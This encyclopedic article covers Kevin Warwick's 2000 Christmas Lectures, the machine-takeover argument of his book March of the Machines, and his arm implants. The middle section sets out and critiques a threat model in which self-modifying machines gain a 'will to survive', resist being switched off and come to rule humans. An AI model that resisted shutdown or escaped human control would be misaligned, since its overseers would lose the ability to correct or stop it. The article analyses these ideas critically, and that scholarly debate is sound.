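# Kevin Warwick's 2000 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, "The Rise of the Robots"

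## The five lectures and what they showed

In the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a yearly series, a scientist explains one subject to young people before an audience in London. British television has carried every series since 1966. John Millington, the institution's professor of mechanics, gave the first series in December 1825, according to the Royal Institution's *The origin of the CHRISTMAS LECTURES*. The electricity pioneer Michael Faraday gave nineteen series, and later lecturers include Carl Sagan and David Attenborough.

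Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, gave the December 2000 lectures, titled "The Rise of the Robots". The five lectures covered human-shaped robots, machines that think, robots that work at a distance, cyborgs (part human, part machine) and how much control people hand over to machines. Warwick had already argued in print that machines would come to rule humans, and a society of British AI researchers publicly protested against his selection.

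### Warwick in 2000

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Simple examples are a heating system that adjusts itself to the temperature of a room and a hand that slows down as it nears a cup. In Abram's *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), an interview for the charity Archives of IT, Warwick described the field as the interaction of humans and machines, "looking at the whole system, how it all works together", and said this lets a researcher do more or less anything. His lectures were similarly broad, covering both bomb disposal and pacemakers.

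Warwick left school at 16 and worked in telephone exchanges from 1970 to 1976 for what became British Telecom, first as an apprentice and then as a technician. He taught himself A-level physics during coffee breaks from a textbook of about 800 pages. He took a first-class degree in electrical engineering at Aston University, then did doctoral research at Imperial College London on computer control, which meant working out how to make a computer run a heating system or a robot without it becoming unstable. At Newcastle University, between 1982 and 1985, he and a colleague won a large European grant for a robot that could inspect a pot of mixed parts, choose a bolt or a screw, and pick it up. After posts at Oxford and the University of Warwick, he joined Reading in the summer of 1988 as professor and head of department. The department had about seven academics and too few students, and he told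 Abram that his job was to make the course more interesting and bring in research income.

When the journalist Harriet Swain toured Warwick's department for *The latest in silicon implants* (1998), machines there were playing with yo-yos and catching balls, and she judged that Warwick "clearly loves the publicity". By 2000, the public knew him for *March of the Machines*, his 1997 book about machines taking over, and for the chip that a doctor put in his arm for nine days in 1998. Another popular book, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence*, came out just before the lectures. He was also a working engineer with more than 300 research papers, according to a December 2000 profile in Times Higher Education.

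The Royal Institution already knew Warwick, who had given a talk there on 10 November 1999 on linking human and machine brains, according to London's Screen Archives' catalogue entry *RI Public Lectures*. Its pamphlet on his career included the phrase "Britain's leading prophet of the robot age", which a diary item in Times Higher Education picked out in September 2000. The phrase came from Gillian Anderson, an actress in *The X-Files*.

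### Broadcast and surviving recordings

Windfall Films made the programmes for Channel 4, with David Dugan as executive producer and Carlo Massarella as producer. This was Channel 4's first series of the lectures, which the BBC had shown every year since 1966. Warwick began lecturing in the week of 14 December, according to Sian Griffiths's *Slaves of the machines* (Times Higher Education, 2000). Channel 4 then broadcast one lecture a day from Tuesday 26 to Saturday 30 December. Times Higher Education listed the first at 11.30am, the next three at about noon and the last at 4.15pm. Warwick repeated the lectures in Asia in 2001.

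Recordings survive, but none is easy to see. The Royal Institution has put many past series online and is still locating and uploading this one. London's Screen Archives' *RI Christmas Lectures Collections Reference Copy* is a disc of all five lectures. The archive lists it as not currently available but takes enquiries about viewing. Wellcome Collection's *Royal Institution Christmas lectures for 2000. Pt. 4, Rise of the robots* (2000) is a video cassette of the fourth lecture, held in closed stores. Without an openly available recording or a transcript, any account of the series rests on broadcast descriptions and archive catalogues, which give the topics and questions but hardly any of the demonstrations.

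The sources disagree about the number of programmes, their length and some of the titles. Windfall Films' *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, the producer's own page, lists three programmes of 60 minutes. The three is almost certainly a mistake, since Channel 4 had five slots and the Royal Institution has five titles. The 60 minutes probably includes advertisements, since an hour on a commercial channel leaves about 50 minutes without them, which is the running time in the broadcast descriptions. The Royal Institution calls the second lecture "Things that Think", but London's Screen Archives' *RI 6 Christmas Lectures Kevin Warwick 2000-1 Rise of the Robots* lists it as "Hypersense". The Times Higher Education profile gives the whole series a different name, "Robots, cyborgs: the future for humans". These may have been working titles dropped late in production.

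### The lectures in order

TheTVDB, a volunteer-edited television database, has descriptions of four of the five lectures. Its 2020 entry for *Anatomy of an Android* matches Windfall's summary almost word for word, so the text probably comes from the 2000 publicity. The text is sales copy, and its rhetorical questions may come more from a press office than from Warwick.

"Anatomy of an Android" was about robots shaped like the human body. It began with robots as helpers, then moved on to a worry about who would be best suited to thrive in the future if engineers had made machines better, faster and stronger than people. Physical superiority alone is no cause for alarm, since a crane is stronger than any person and nobody fears for the human race because of it. The worry depends on a further condition, given at the end of the lecture's description, that such machines "can think for themselves".

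"Things that Think", the only lecture for which no description has surfaced, presumably dealt with whether robots can think. In *QI*, Warwick treated intelligence as having many dimensions that no single number could capture. He told Abram that machines, like cows and spiders, are intelligent in a different way from humans, partly because of their senses. A robot with different sensors, he said, experiences different things and so learns different things. If the lecture took this view, "Hypersense" would have suited it quite well, but this is conjecture. Griffiths expected Warwick to bring the Seven Dwarfs (a set of robots from Reading) and a robot cat called Hissing Syd, but no surviving record places them in a particular lecture.

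"Remote Robots" covered the use of robots in places too dangerous for people and in procedures that need more precision than a human hand has. TheTVDB's *Remote Robots* (2020) calls robots "our best allies" in both cases. The examples were robots that defuse bombs, travel to distant planets, and operate on a patient on the other side of the world. The lecture also included a live satellite link to a robot astronaut that worked with the help of virtual reality and would, according to the publicity, "control space shuttle missions in the future".

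That last promise was too grand. The description doesn't name the machine, but it was most likely Robonaut, a robot with a human-like upper body and two arms that NASA was then developing. Its engineers wanted only a robot that could use spacewalkers' tools, work safely beside a crew member, and get outside in an emergency without the several hours an astronaut needs to prepare. In bomb disposal and remote surgery, too, a person usually makes the decisions and uses the robot to act from a distance. So this lecture gave little support to the idea of machines as rivals to people.

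"Bionic Bodies" was about who counts as a cyborg. It began with examples from film and television, Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator and the Borg of *Star Trek*, and then explained that cyborgs already exist. According to TheTVDB's *Bionic Bodies* (2020), people with replacement limbs, heart pacemakers, cochlear implants (which give deaf people a sense of sound by stimulating the hearing nerve) or an electronic "eye" are all technically cyborgs. The lecture then covered chips that release medicine in exact amounts and computers in clothes and jewellery.

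The claim that cyborgs are real is true on this definition, because the ordinary medicine of 2000 could already produce them. Three months earlier, *The race to control the robot* (Warwick, 2000), an article for teachers, had described cyborgs more ambitiously, as part-human, part-technological creatures that "evolve from humans as super beings". A pacemaker only restores a lost function, so it is weak evidence that we will soon see super beings with functions no healthy person has. The publicity doesn't show how clearly Warwick explained this difference to his young audience. The Wellcome Collection entry for the cassette suggests a fairly sober hour on the history of medical prosthetics, mechanical and electronic, with speculation about where they might go.

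In the last lecture, "I, Robot", named after Isaac Asimov's book of robot stories, Warwick asked whether people are giving too much control to machines. Machines had long ago taken over dull physical work. By the time of the lecture, according to TheTVDB's *I, Robot* (2020), computer systems were trading on stock markets, running trains and flying passenger aircraft, and some robots could act independently of humans and communicate with other robots across the internet. Warwick considered the dangers of letting robots develop their own artificial intelligence, and also called the new century a very exciting time for science.

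An autopilot is a robot only in the loose sense in which Warwick used the word. In the article for teachers, he applied it to aeroplanes, dishwashers and banking machines. This loose usage matters for the argument because the examples in "I, Robot" are all cases of people choosing to delegate. An airline that hands flying to a computer can in principle take it back, though cost, habit or the loss of pilots who know how to fly might stop it. A machine taking control of its own accord is a different danger, and none of Warwick's examples of trains, trades and aircraft showed it.

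### What Warwick wanted children to learn

Warwick's article for teachers appeared in the *TES*, the British weekly for schools, on 8 September 2000, with a note that he would be giving the Christmas Lectures. It is the best guide to his aims. Early on he asked a question close to the one in "I, Robot": "Can we stay in control of robots more intelligent than ourselves?" Most of the rest was practical advice on getting pupils to build robots.

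His main example was a competition his department had run that July, in which children aged eight to eleven from 22 schools in the UK and Ireland built robots with Lego Mindstorms, a robot-making kit for the home. Each team's robot had to get round a course as fast as possible, ideally by following a black line. Building it taught the children about gears, motors and turning. They then had to write the robot's behaviour on a computer and download it into the machine. Warwick thought this taught them something about minds as well as software, namely what it means for a robot to "think" and to change its decision. The robots could sense by touch or infra-red, and the children decided how strongly a robot should react to a touch.

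Warwick suggested classroom activities for different ages. Children under eight could make windmills and water wheels, try to build a walking machine, and assemble simple programs on a screen. He wrote "shame on you" to teachers who thought them too young for computers. Pupils aged 11 to 14 could control a robot remotely over the internet, which brought the subject of "Remote Robots" into the classroom. They would face the same problem as the controllers of the Mars Pathfinder probe, who could see only through their vehicle's cameras. For students aged 14 to 18, he suggested setting a problem without saying whether it had a solution and letting them find out.

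Warwick treated failure as part of the lesson. Two of his undergraduates had once built a robot to run a half-marathon by following an infra-red transmitter on his waist. The day was sunny, and the robot headed towards the sun, which emits a great deal of infra-red, and hit the kerb. Warwick told teachers that it had followed him at first, but in Swain's earlier account it went the wrong way from the start. He told the teachers the story as a joke with a moral about how much the students had learned. When he later spoke to Abram, he drew a more pointed lesson, that the robot saw the world differently from its makers and did what they had set it to do instead of what they wanted.

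The article ends optimistically, with Warwick promising cyborgs "shortly", a radio link from brain to internet, and perhaps one day conversation by thought. He also gave an answer of sorts to his question about control, saying that children who grow up with computers and robots will be the ones to "control what happens to us all". Readers of *March of the Machines* might have wondered how that was possible if machines were going to rule, but it was still a good reason for a ten-year-old to start building with Lego.

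### How much of the series was about danger

Judging by the publicity, danger took up the smaller part of the lectures. The four surviving descriptions contain 33 sentences, and five of those raise the prospect of machines overtaking people or escaping their control. Three are in the description of "Anatomy of an Android" and two in that of "I, Robot". "Remote Robots" and "Bionic Bodies" have none, apart from a reference to the Terminator. The worry therefore came up at the start and end of the series, while the middle was largely about machines that save lives or repair bodies. Publicity is a poor measure of time on stage, however, and the count excludes "Things that Think", where the worry might well have come up.

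Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, told Times Higher Education (*Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility*, 2000) that the lectures were meant "to enthuse young people about science", not to showcase Warwick's research. Even the researchers who objected to Warwick thought he "probably will not scare the children" with talk of slavery to robots, as they wrote in Times Higher Education's *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* before Channel 4 had shown any of the series.

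One audience member, Ralph Rayner, who attended all the lectures with his youngest son, wrote to the same paper in January 2001 that he had found them "balanced and thought-provoking". He was hardly neutral, since he was answering the critics and the Christmas Lectures of his own youth had given him his interest in science.

On 31 December, the day after "I, Robot", Warwick was also due to appear in a BBC Radio 4 programme about HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to the Times Higher Education listing, the programme was about whether HAL was likely to become reality.

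## The argument of "March of the Machines" that machines will rule

In his last Christmas lecture, "I, Robot", Warwick asked whether people were giving machines too much control. He had already given his answer in *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997), which predicted that robots would become far more intelligent than humans and might then treat them as humans treat animals today. The book is chatty and has little technical detail, and its takeover argument is scattered among anecdotes about robots at Reading. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), published the day after the book, gives a shorter version. Andrew (1999) later reviewed a slightly revised edition of the book, retitled *In the Mind of the Machine*.

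### From intelligence to rule

The takeover argument has six steps.

1. Humans dominate the earth because they are the most intelligent species on it. Many animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans, because nothing limits them as the skull limits the brain. Engineers can add memory and processors, and can spread one system across a network.
3. Automation pays, so businesses keep handing work and decisions to machines.
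4. Some machines will modify themselves. Those that change in the direction of a "will to survive" will resist people who try to switch them off.
5. Armies compete, and a weapon that waits for a human decision loses to one that doesn't. Each side therefore gives its weapons more autonomy.
6. Humans come to depend on machines that are cleverer than they are and that they can't turn off. From then on the machines rule.

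Warwick's argument is strongest at the step about weapons. His example was a defence system that answers an attack automatically, with missiles or a squadron of pilotless aircraft. If both sides have one, each gains by firing first, so each has a reason to let the system decide. A government that switches off its system during a crisis leaves itself exposed. The argument holds even if the machines are not malicious, because it depends on two governments distrusting each other, as some always have.

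He also argued that machine intelligence has no ceiling. Computers were already ahead of people in speed, memory and calculation, and engineers could give them senses that people lack, such as ultrasound and X-ray vision. Andrew accepted that networks can grow and brains can't, but thought this observation far too simple to settle how the two compare. Adding hardware to a machine doesn't automatically make it more intelligent.

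The argument starts by assuming that intelligence explains human dominance. Warwick called the logic "fairly simple" when Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*, asked him for evidence, and he began from this same claim. Yet his own article contains a counter-example. If someone were born with 1,000 times the normal human brain power, he wrote, people could drop this superhuman into the Thames at night and the threat would be over. Intelligence alone doesn't bring dominance, because the superhuman is still one person with one body. Machines might overcome this limit through numbers or access to weapons, but those advantages need arguing for as well. Humphrys (2000), in *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, a talk at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts, suggested that people aren't very intelligent individually and that most human intelligence is in culture, books and other people.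 A newly built machine would have no such society and would have to develop one on a planet already full of humans.

The will to survive has the least support, and the idea of a rebellion depends on it. *The rise of robo sapiens* (Nelson, 1997) quoted Warwick as saying that a machine of human intelligence "will decide it doesn't want to be ordered around". A proud person behaves this way, but Warwick gave no reason why a machine would. The book begins to give one by borrowing from evolution. It argues that among machines that modify themselves, those that resist being switched off will stay on. This works only if machines vary and multiply without people choosing which to keep. If people do choose, they will scrap any machine they notice resisting being switched off.

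AI researchers later found a better argument that does not depend on evolution. A machine will do worse at almost any task if someone turns it off, so a machine that plans well has a reason to keep running, even if it has no wish to live.

Warwick uses an analogy to argue from machine rule to machine cruelty. Connor (1995) reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'* that Warwick told a British Association meeting that humans can't count on robots being "nice and generous" when humans are neither to less intelligent animals. In the book he extended this to machines that hunt people for sport and stage gladiatorial combats. But people farm animals because they like meat, and a machine would need some motive of its own to mistreat people.

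### What the Reading robots learned

Warwick's evidence that machines were on this path came largely from the Seven Dwarfs, his department's three-wheeled robots, each about six inches square. They avoided obstacles, looked for a recharging station when they needed one, and improved with practice. Later versions also exchanged simple signals.

The best-known experiment, in the second half of the 1990s, linked a robot in Reading, called Bashful, with one at the University at Buffalo in New York State, called Happy. Goldbaum described it in *Robot Teachers* for the Buffalo university newspaper. The Reading team had given both robots two rules, which it called instincts: going forward is good, and so is moving away from objects. Each robot had four ultrasonic sensors for judging distance. Bashful radioed what it had learned about getting round an enclosure to a computer in its laboratory, which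 passed the information to Happy over the internet. Happy stood still while the information arrived, then moved erratically, and was soon gliding about without touching the cardboard wall. At one point it began to hit the wall, because the floor was slippery or its wheels were dusty, and after a few moments it slowed down. The two robots also swapped the roles of teacher and pupil.

Goldbaum didn't describe what the messages contained, but related work at Reading gives a good idea of what one robot can usefully send another. In a doctoral thesis, *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, Kelly used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to rewards and punishments. Each robot broadcast its situation, the action it tried and the reward it received. Suppose a robot finds a wall close on its left, turns right and gets a reward.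 Every robot that receives the message then becomes more likely to turn right in that situation, as if it had made the turn itself. Sharing experience made learning faster and the results more robust. Kelly also found that reward alone worked much better than punishment alone, though a combination was best. In *Faster learning of control parameters through sharing experiences of autonomous mobile robots*, Kelly and Keating (1998) reported a similar gain when two robots learned to avoid obstacles at the same time.

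Happy really did learn, since nobody wrote out its turns in advance and it adjusted to a floor that was giving it trouble. In Salon's 1999 profile *Professor cyborg*, Warwick called the experiment "a fairly simple demonstration that robots do learn and adapt". But he went straight on to talk about intelligent robots that could do things no one had imagined and create their own languages. By 2004 the American publisher of Warwick's *March of the Machines* described robots in its advertising that already had their own language and could "behave as they wish with regard to human beings".

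The robots in Reading and Buffalo had no wishes about human beings. People had chosen the two rules, and the robots got better at following them. Switching a robot off erased everything it had learned from the other robot, and neither did anything to prevent this. The Dwarfs came closest to self-preservation when they searched for a recharging station, which they did because the laboratory needed them charged to be of use.

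Words such as "leader" made the robots seem closer to a takeover than they were. The Independent's *2001 and all that* reviewed a programme on which Warwick said that leaders emerged among his robots. The critic complained that no one asked what leadership could mean in a robot, and that the path from there to a takeover "remained fuzzy". In Kelly's thesis, a leader is simply a robot for the others to steer by. Robots without a leader or a destination clumped together because nothing made them go anywhere, but they moved as a flock once Kelly introduced a changing leader.

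### The robot that drove at the sun

A failed student project, the half-marathon robot that Warwick described to teachers, is better evidence of how machines become dangerous. The robot was called Roger, after Roger Bannister, the first sub-four-minute miler. Warwick told Abram that the students designed it to stay two metres behind the infra-red transmitter on Warwick's belt.

The students wanted a robot that followed Warwick. Roger couldn't recognise him, so they made it follow the infra-red from his belt. This works on a dull day, when Warwick is the strongest source of infra-red in front of the robot. If he pulls ahead, the robot speeds up until the gap is two metres again. On race day the sun, a far stronger source, drew Roger off course, and some of the students were in tears. Warwick said the robot was "trying to get two metres away from the sun". The sun is about 150 million kilometres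 away, so the gap stayed practically the same however far Roger drove, and nothing made it slow down before the kerb.

Roger was working properly and followed its instructions. The students had designed it to follow infra-red when they wanted it to follow Warwick, and nobody noticed the difference until sunlight interfered. The repair would have been simple, since television remote controls solve the same problem with daylight by flickering at a set rate that the receiver can pick out.

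A robot with a will to survive would have avoided the kerb. Roger did damage by carrying out its task, and a heavier vehicle with the same fault could have killed a runner. A machine can be dangerous in this way without being very intelligent or rebelling, so the danger remains even if the fourth step of the takeover argument is wrong. Warwick was making much the same point by 2019, when he told Abram that a fairly simple machine could be dangerous just by learning something its makers didn't expect. His example was a fighting machine that learns for itself who its enemies are and picks the wrong side.

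### Objections and replies

Don Braben, reviewing the book for *New Scientist* in May 1997, complained that Warwick never clearly defined intelligence, although his whole thesis depends on it. Andrew thought that for most of the book Warwick equated intelligence with the power to dominate. By that definition the most intelligent beings will certainly rule, but only because "intelligent" already means able to dominate. Warwick's best reply would be to drop the definition, list the abilities that help in gaining control, such as long-range planning or breaking into computers, and ask whether machines have overtaken people in each. This would remove the circularity, but Warwick could no longer be certain that machines will rule, because a machine may be far ahead of people in one of these abilities and hopeless in another.

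In a *New Statesman* review published a few weeks earlier, John Durant objected that Warwick treated machines as people. In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then lost the match. Warwick wrote that it had "let Kasparov win" after showing him who was the better player. Durant couldn't tell how serious Warwick was. The remark may be a harmless joke, but it is worthless as evidence because Deep Blue could not want to lose. Warwick was right about where chess was heading, as the computer beat Kasparov in a rematch in May 1997, but it did so by searching through moves, without wanting to win.

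Durant also held that computers are expressions of human power and that "we use the machines; they don't use us". That was a fair description of 1997. But people can use a thing and still lose control of it, as an airline would if its pilots forgot how to fly. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, reported a warning that people are ceding more and more of their thinking and decisions to AI, leading to what the experts call "gradual disempowerment". This supports Warwick's conclusion about lost control without assuming that machines want anything.

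Humphrys objected on political grounds that Warwick imagined a totalitarian society without explaining how it would arise, or why people would give up freedom and democracy just because a new technology exists. Warwick's best answer is that nobody would have to decide to give them up. In 1997 he asked his readers to imagine trying to switch off the internet, which was already too big and which people already depended on too much. He gave Abram the same answer in 2019, saying that the danger was an AI network rather than a computer in the corner with a switch, and that in practice nobody can switch the internet off.

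This is a good reply to anyone who thinks being able to pull the plug is protection enough, but it confuses a machine that people depend on with one that resists them. The internet is hard to switch off because no one person runs it and because billions of people would suffer without it. It doesn't resist its operators, who can still close a service or shut down a data centre. Dependence of this sort could leave people with little say in how their society runs. Andrew thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" about a deliberate takeover, but he took dependence seriously, fearing that people would come to rely on machines that seemed dependable and then meet an unforeseen bug. But dependence doesn't lead to the "human farms" of Warwick's article, which require machines with plans of their own, and Humphrys's question about that part of the argument is still unanswered.

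V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, called Warwick's predictions of rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They saw machines as man-made human organs that extend what people do. That description fits a crane or a pacemaker much better than a machine that keeps acting with nobody in charge of it. They added that people could send other machines against any that rebelled, and Andrew agreed. He thought the right comparison was between a breakaway faction of machines and human brains working with loyal machines, which made a takeover look rather less likely. This is probably the best objection to the book, but it assumes that machines go wrong separately. If thousands of them run the same software, they share its faults, and the loyal ones may fail in the same conditions as the rebels.

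Medvedev and Aldasheva also expected people to program AIs with human goals. They argued that a few AIs might go wrong, but that society already copes with human maniacs. Roger is a small piece of evidence against relying on programmed goals, since its builders controlled the whole design and still gave it the wrong goal. Warwick told Salon that it was "a complete load of rubbish" to believe that humans can always determine what programmed machines will do. The comparison with maniacs also leaves out scale, since a program, unlike a person, can run in many copies at once.

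Durant's last question was why Warwick, if he believed all this, went on building intelligent machines. Salon also noticed that Warwick said humans would be "crazy and stupid" to give machines power over the world, then began describing how to make the Seven Dwarfs cleverer. His conduct doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. It was also defensible, because if competition drives the technology, one professor can't stop it by quitting. He could warn people and work on the remedy he favoured, joining human brains to machines. According to the bookseller's description of *March of the Machines*, he also wanted an urgent anti-proliferation treaty. A treaty makes sense only if people can still choose to stop, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in the book that "we will rapidly become merely an insignificant historical dot".

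### The forecasts by date

Most of the takeover argument cannot be tested in advance, but Warwick and his publishers also gave many dates. The boldest appeared in the blurb of the 1997 edition and in the bookseller's description. Warwick had been more cautious two years earlier, in a talk that Connor reported, and he gave Salon a later date than the bookseller's. In 2019, the interviewer for OpenMind's *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems* reminded him of another forecast, from 2013.

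| Made in | Source | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Connor | A computer that matches some human thinking abilities within 50 years | By 2045 |
| 1995 | Connor | A takeover could begin by the end of the next century | By 2100 |
| 1997 | Publisher's blurb | Robots with the brain power of cats within five years | By 2002 |
| 1997 | Publisher's blurb | Robots more intelligent than humans in ten to 50 years | 2007 to 2047 |
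| 1997 | Bookseller's description | Robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years | 2007 |
| 1999 | Salon | Computer brains with roughly human power in 20 to 30 years | 2019 to 2029 |
| 2013 | OpenMind | A robot with a brain the size of a human's, perhaps in 10 to 15 years | 2023 to 2028 |

The cat forecast failed. The Roomba, a robot that did reach the shops in 2002, was a vacuum cleaner that changed direction when it bumped into furniture. The bookseller's starting point, that Warwick's robots had the brain power of a wasp, was also generous. A wasp can fly, hunt and find its way back to the nest, while the Reading robots steered round a cardboard wall. The ten-year forecast of human-level robots by 2007 failed too.

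The period from 2007 to 2047 is nearly half over, and the forecast looks good for reasoning but much worse for physical ability. The best AI systems of late 2026 outdo nearly everyone at advanced mathematics and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They don't yet equal the best people at everything, but the forecast period has another two decades to run. The 1999 forecast to Salon, with its limit of 2029, may prove the most accurate of the set. Four-legged robots can run, climb stairs and stay upright when shoved, but none has a cat's full range of movement and perception, and an unfamiliar kitchen is still hard for a robot.

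The forecast depends heavily on what counts as a robot. According to Andrew, Warwick used "robot" and "machine" interchangeably and included computer networks with no body. Under that definition, the forecast requires only that machines be able to reason.

Hardly anyone in this argument expected the abilities to arrive in the order they did. The blurb went from insects to cats to humans. Humphrys, who thought Warwick far too hasty, also expected animal-level AI first, and wondered whether there would be a robotic chimpanzee by 2100. Warwick had at least considered intelligence without a body, writing in the 1997 article that intelligent networks with no physical means of acting on the world would be "limited to" taking over the banks, running the Stock Exchange and arranging trade.

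## The implants of 1998 and 2002

Warwick thought that if machines were going to become more intelligent than people, people should join them. In *Cyborg 1.0*, a February 2000 article for *Wired*, he proposed linking people to intelligent machines through implanted chips to create "superhumans". Otherwise, he wrote, machines would rule and humans would become second-class citizens. In October 2001 he gave a talk on the same theme to the Edinburgh branch of the British Computer Society. According to the abstract, humans can stay in control of machines, however intelligent, only if the two are physically linked. His implants in 1998 and 2002 were meant as first steps towards such a link.

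### Whether merging would keep people in control

Warwick expected a link to the brain to give people phenomenal mathematical ability, the memory of the whole internet and an understanding of the world in more than three dimensions. But to stay in control of a machine, a person has to understand what it is about to do, judge whether it should, and stop it in time. Screens and keyboards already let people do this at a modest speed, so an implant helps only if the delay lies in getting information in and out of the head. If people are slowed by the thinking itself, a faster connection delivers more than they can absorb. Warwick could reply that the machine would share the thinking, but the machine half would then settle every question too hard for the human half, including the ones that control depends on.

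His own argument that competing armies will give their weapons more autonomy also counts against the remedy. A soldier with an implant might react faster than one with a joystick, but a weapon with no soldier would be faster than both. Armies would therefore still have the same reason to leave the human out.

Warwick acknowledged that humans might not direct the joined system. He told Collins, science reporter of the *New Zealand Herald*, that people could call on the global network's memory and intellect just by thinking. In return, the network would draw information from its "cyborg nodes" and give them jobs to do. This could describe a partnership or a job with a demanding employer, and he didn't explain what would keep the first from becoming the second. He also expected the link to change people's values, and wrote in *Wired* that machines might come to matter more to a cyborg than another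 human life. Such a cyborg might well stay in control, but would be a poor guardian of everyone else's interests. In a 2007 talk, Warwick also said that implants could let one group of people control another.

In *March of the Machines*, Warwick feared that machines would treat humans as humans treat animals. His remedy, merging with machines, would leave people who refuse in much the same position, but under cyborgs. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, a profile of Warwick at 54, quotes him as saying that these people will be "some sort of subspecies", like cows today. The most defensible version of his case is a modest one from the *Wired* article, that merging gives humans "a chance to hang in there a bit longer".

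### The transponder of 1998

The first implant grew out of a system that already tracked people in Warwick's department building. Warwick told Abram that the system could follow staff from doorway to doorway by their smartcards, so that researchers could study habits such as when someone went for coffee. In 1996 or 1997 he and a few colleagues began arguing about whether to put the technology inside a person. They had a suitable part, a small glass tube of chips from Texas Instruments, designed to identify the computer it was placed in. When they tried to sterilise one by boiling it, it exploded, so Warwick's GP, George Boulos, used an oven instead.

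On the afternoon of 24 August 1998, Boulos made a hole in Warwick's upper left arm, pushed a capsule between the skin and muscle, and closed the cut with a couple of stitches. Warwick's *Upgrading Humans via Implants* (2008) gives the capsule's size as 22 mm by 4 mm, and he told Abram that it was about 2.5 cm long. It was a battery-free transponder, a chip that answers a radio signal with an identifying code.

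1. Warwick walked through a doorway fitted with a coil of wire that carried an electric current.
2. The antenna in the capsule picked up enough power from the coil to run the chip.
3. The chip transmitted its code by radio.
4. The department's computer matched the code to Warwick and acted according to where he was.

A voice box at the main entrance greeted him. The door of his laboratory opened as he approached, the lights came on, and his computer started up and opened his website. The team had put the capsule in his arm because they weren't sure how well the radio link would work, and if a doorway didn't detect the capsule, he could wave his arm until it did.

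Boulos removed the capsule after nine days, though Warwick recalled in 2019 that it was about ten. Warwick told Salon he had worried that the glass might explode or the capsule might move around his body. In *Wired* a few months later, he called the glass "pretty rugged", but a similar capsule broke when he later dropped it on the floor from sitting height.

A badge pinned to his shirt would have opened the same doors, since the department had smartcards and the computer needed only a code from somewhere near the doorway. Warwick replied to this objection in *Wired* that the test was meant to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant. The experiment succeeded on those terms, but there was little doubt that it would, because vets had been putting similar chips into pets for years. Warwick told Abram he was the first person to have one, but he may not have been, because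 the artist Eduardo Kac had put a pet chip in his own ankle in 1997. Warwick later argued that an implant is harder to forget, lose or steal than a card. This is a real advantage, but he couldn't test it by walking round a university building for nine days.

Warwick told Swain that he and the computer seemed "coupled together" like Siamese twins, and that losing the chip was like losing a friend. He spoke to Salon of "linking your brain up". However, the capsule didn't touch any nerves, and he perceived its effects only by seeing doors open and hearing a voice say hello. A badge that did the same things might have made him feel just as attached. His remark about surveillance has more substance, because the computer did know exactly where he was all day. He told Salon that he didn't feel watched, probably because the implant opened doors for him rather than closing them, and he expected other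 people to accept tracking in the same way.

### From plan to operation

Warwick had received only one implant, the transponder, when he gave the Christmas Lectures in December 2000. Anything he said in them about connecting a nerve to a computer was a forecast, including in "Bionic Bodies", the lecture on cyborgs.

In *Wired*, Warwick said he planned to record the nerve signals for moving a finger, for pain, for happiness and for a glass or two of wine, then play them back on another day to see what happened. The Register's *Captain Cyborg promises never to fake an orgasm again*, published in October 2000, before the lectures, reported that his wife Irena would also have an implant. The chips were to cost £250,000 each, and the couple would exchange sensations including movement, pain and sexual excitement over four weeks.

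Warwick had first intended to clip a collar round the nerve and connect it to electronics in another glass capsule. His team could shrink the electronics only to the size of a cigarette packet, and the surgeon Ali Jamous refused to implant anything larger than a cigarette lighter. The team therefore decided to leave the electronics outside the body and implant only an electrode array from Utah that looked like a tiny hairbrush. According to Warwick, researchers had previously used it only in the sciatic nerves of chickens. He told Abram that he had to sign a note promising not to use the arrays on humans.

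The operation took place on 14 March 2002 at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford. Peter Teddy, a consultant neurosurgeon, led it, assisted by Amjad Shad, according to the University of Reading's *Implant to help research into treatment of spinal injuries* (2002). It took two hours, and the BBC filmed all of it. In Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002), Warwick wrote that he didn't need the operation and that it could permanently damage his hand. He put the project's cost at well over £500,000, with three technology companies among the sponsors.

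The surgeons cut into his left arm near the wrist and used air pressure to fire the array into the median nerve, which carries signals to and from much of the hand. The array was 4 mm square and had 100 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long. Wires ran under the skin to a second cut 16 cm up the arm, where they came out to a terminal pad. The team could use only about a quarter of the electrodes at once. The usual figure is 25, but *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) reports 22 wires under the skin.

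The electrodes picked up the small voltages that pass along the nerve when the brain signals the hand to move. Circuits on the arm amplified these voltages, filtered out noise, converted them to digital form and sent them to a computer by cable or radio. The computer could also send pulses of current through the electrodes to the nerve. Warwick felt these pulses, but needed several weeks to learn to recognise them reliably.

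Some critics expected the recordings to be useless because they thought a few electrodes would pick up only an average of the signals from the median nerve's thousands of fibres. Nick Donaldson, a bioengineer at University College London, said in New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) that the work was "good for the entertainment industry" and would contribute nothing to neuroscience. He said this eight days after the operation, before there were any results.

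### What passed through the nerve

*The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, *Archives of Neurology*, 2003) reports the main results. The first test used an artificial hand with sensors for force and slip. Warwick, blindfolded, opened and closed his own hand, and the computer used the nerve signals to move the artificial one. As the artificial fingers tightened on an object, the computer sent pulses back into his nerve, faster for a firmer grip. He learned to hold the object with a suitable amount of force.

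He then repeated this over the internet from Columbia University in New York, with the hand about 3,400 miles away in Reading. The distance made the demonstration more dramatic but added little to the science, since a nerve signal can be sent anywhere once a computer has turned it into data. The feedback was more valuable because it let Warwick judge his grip without looking, whereas a person with an ordinary artificial hand has to watch an egg to avoid crushing it.

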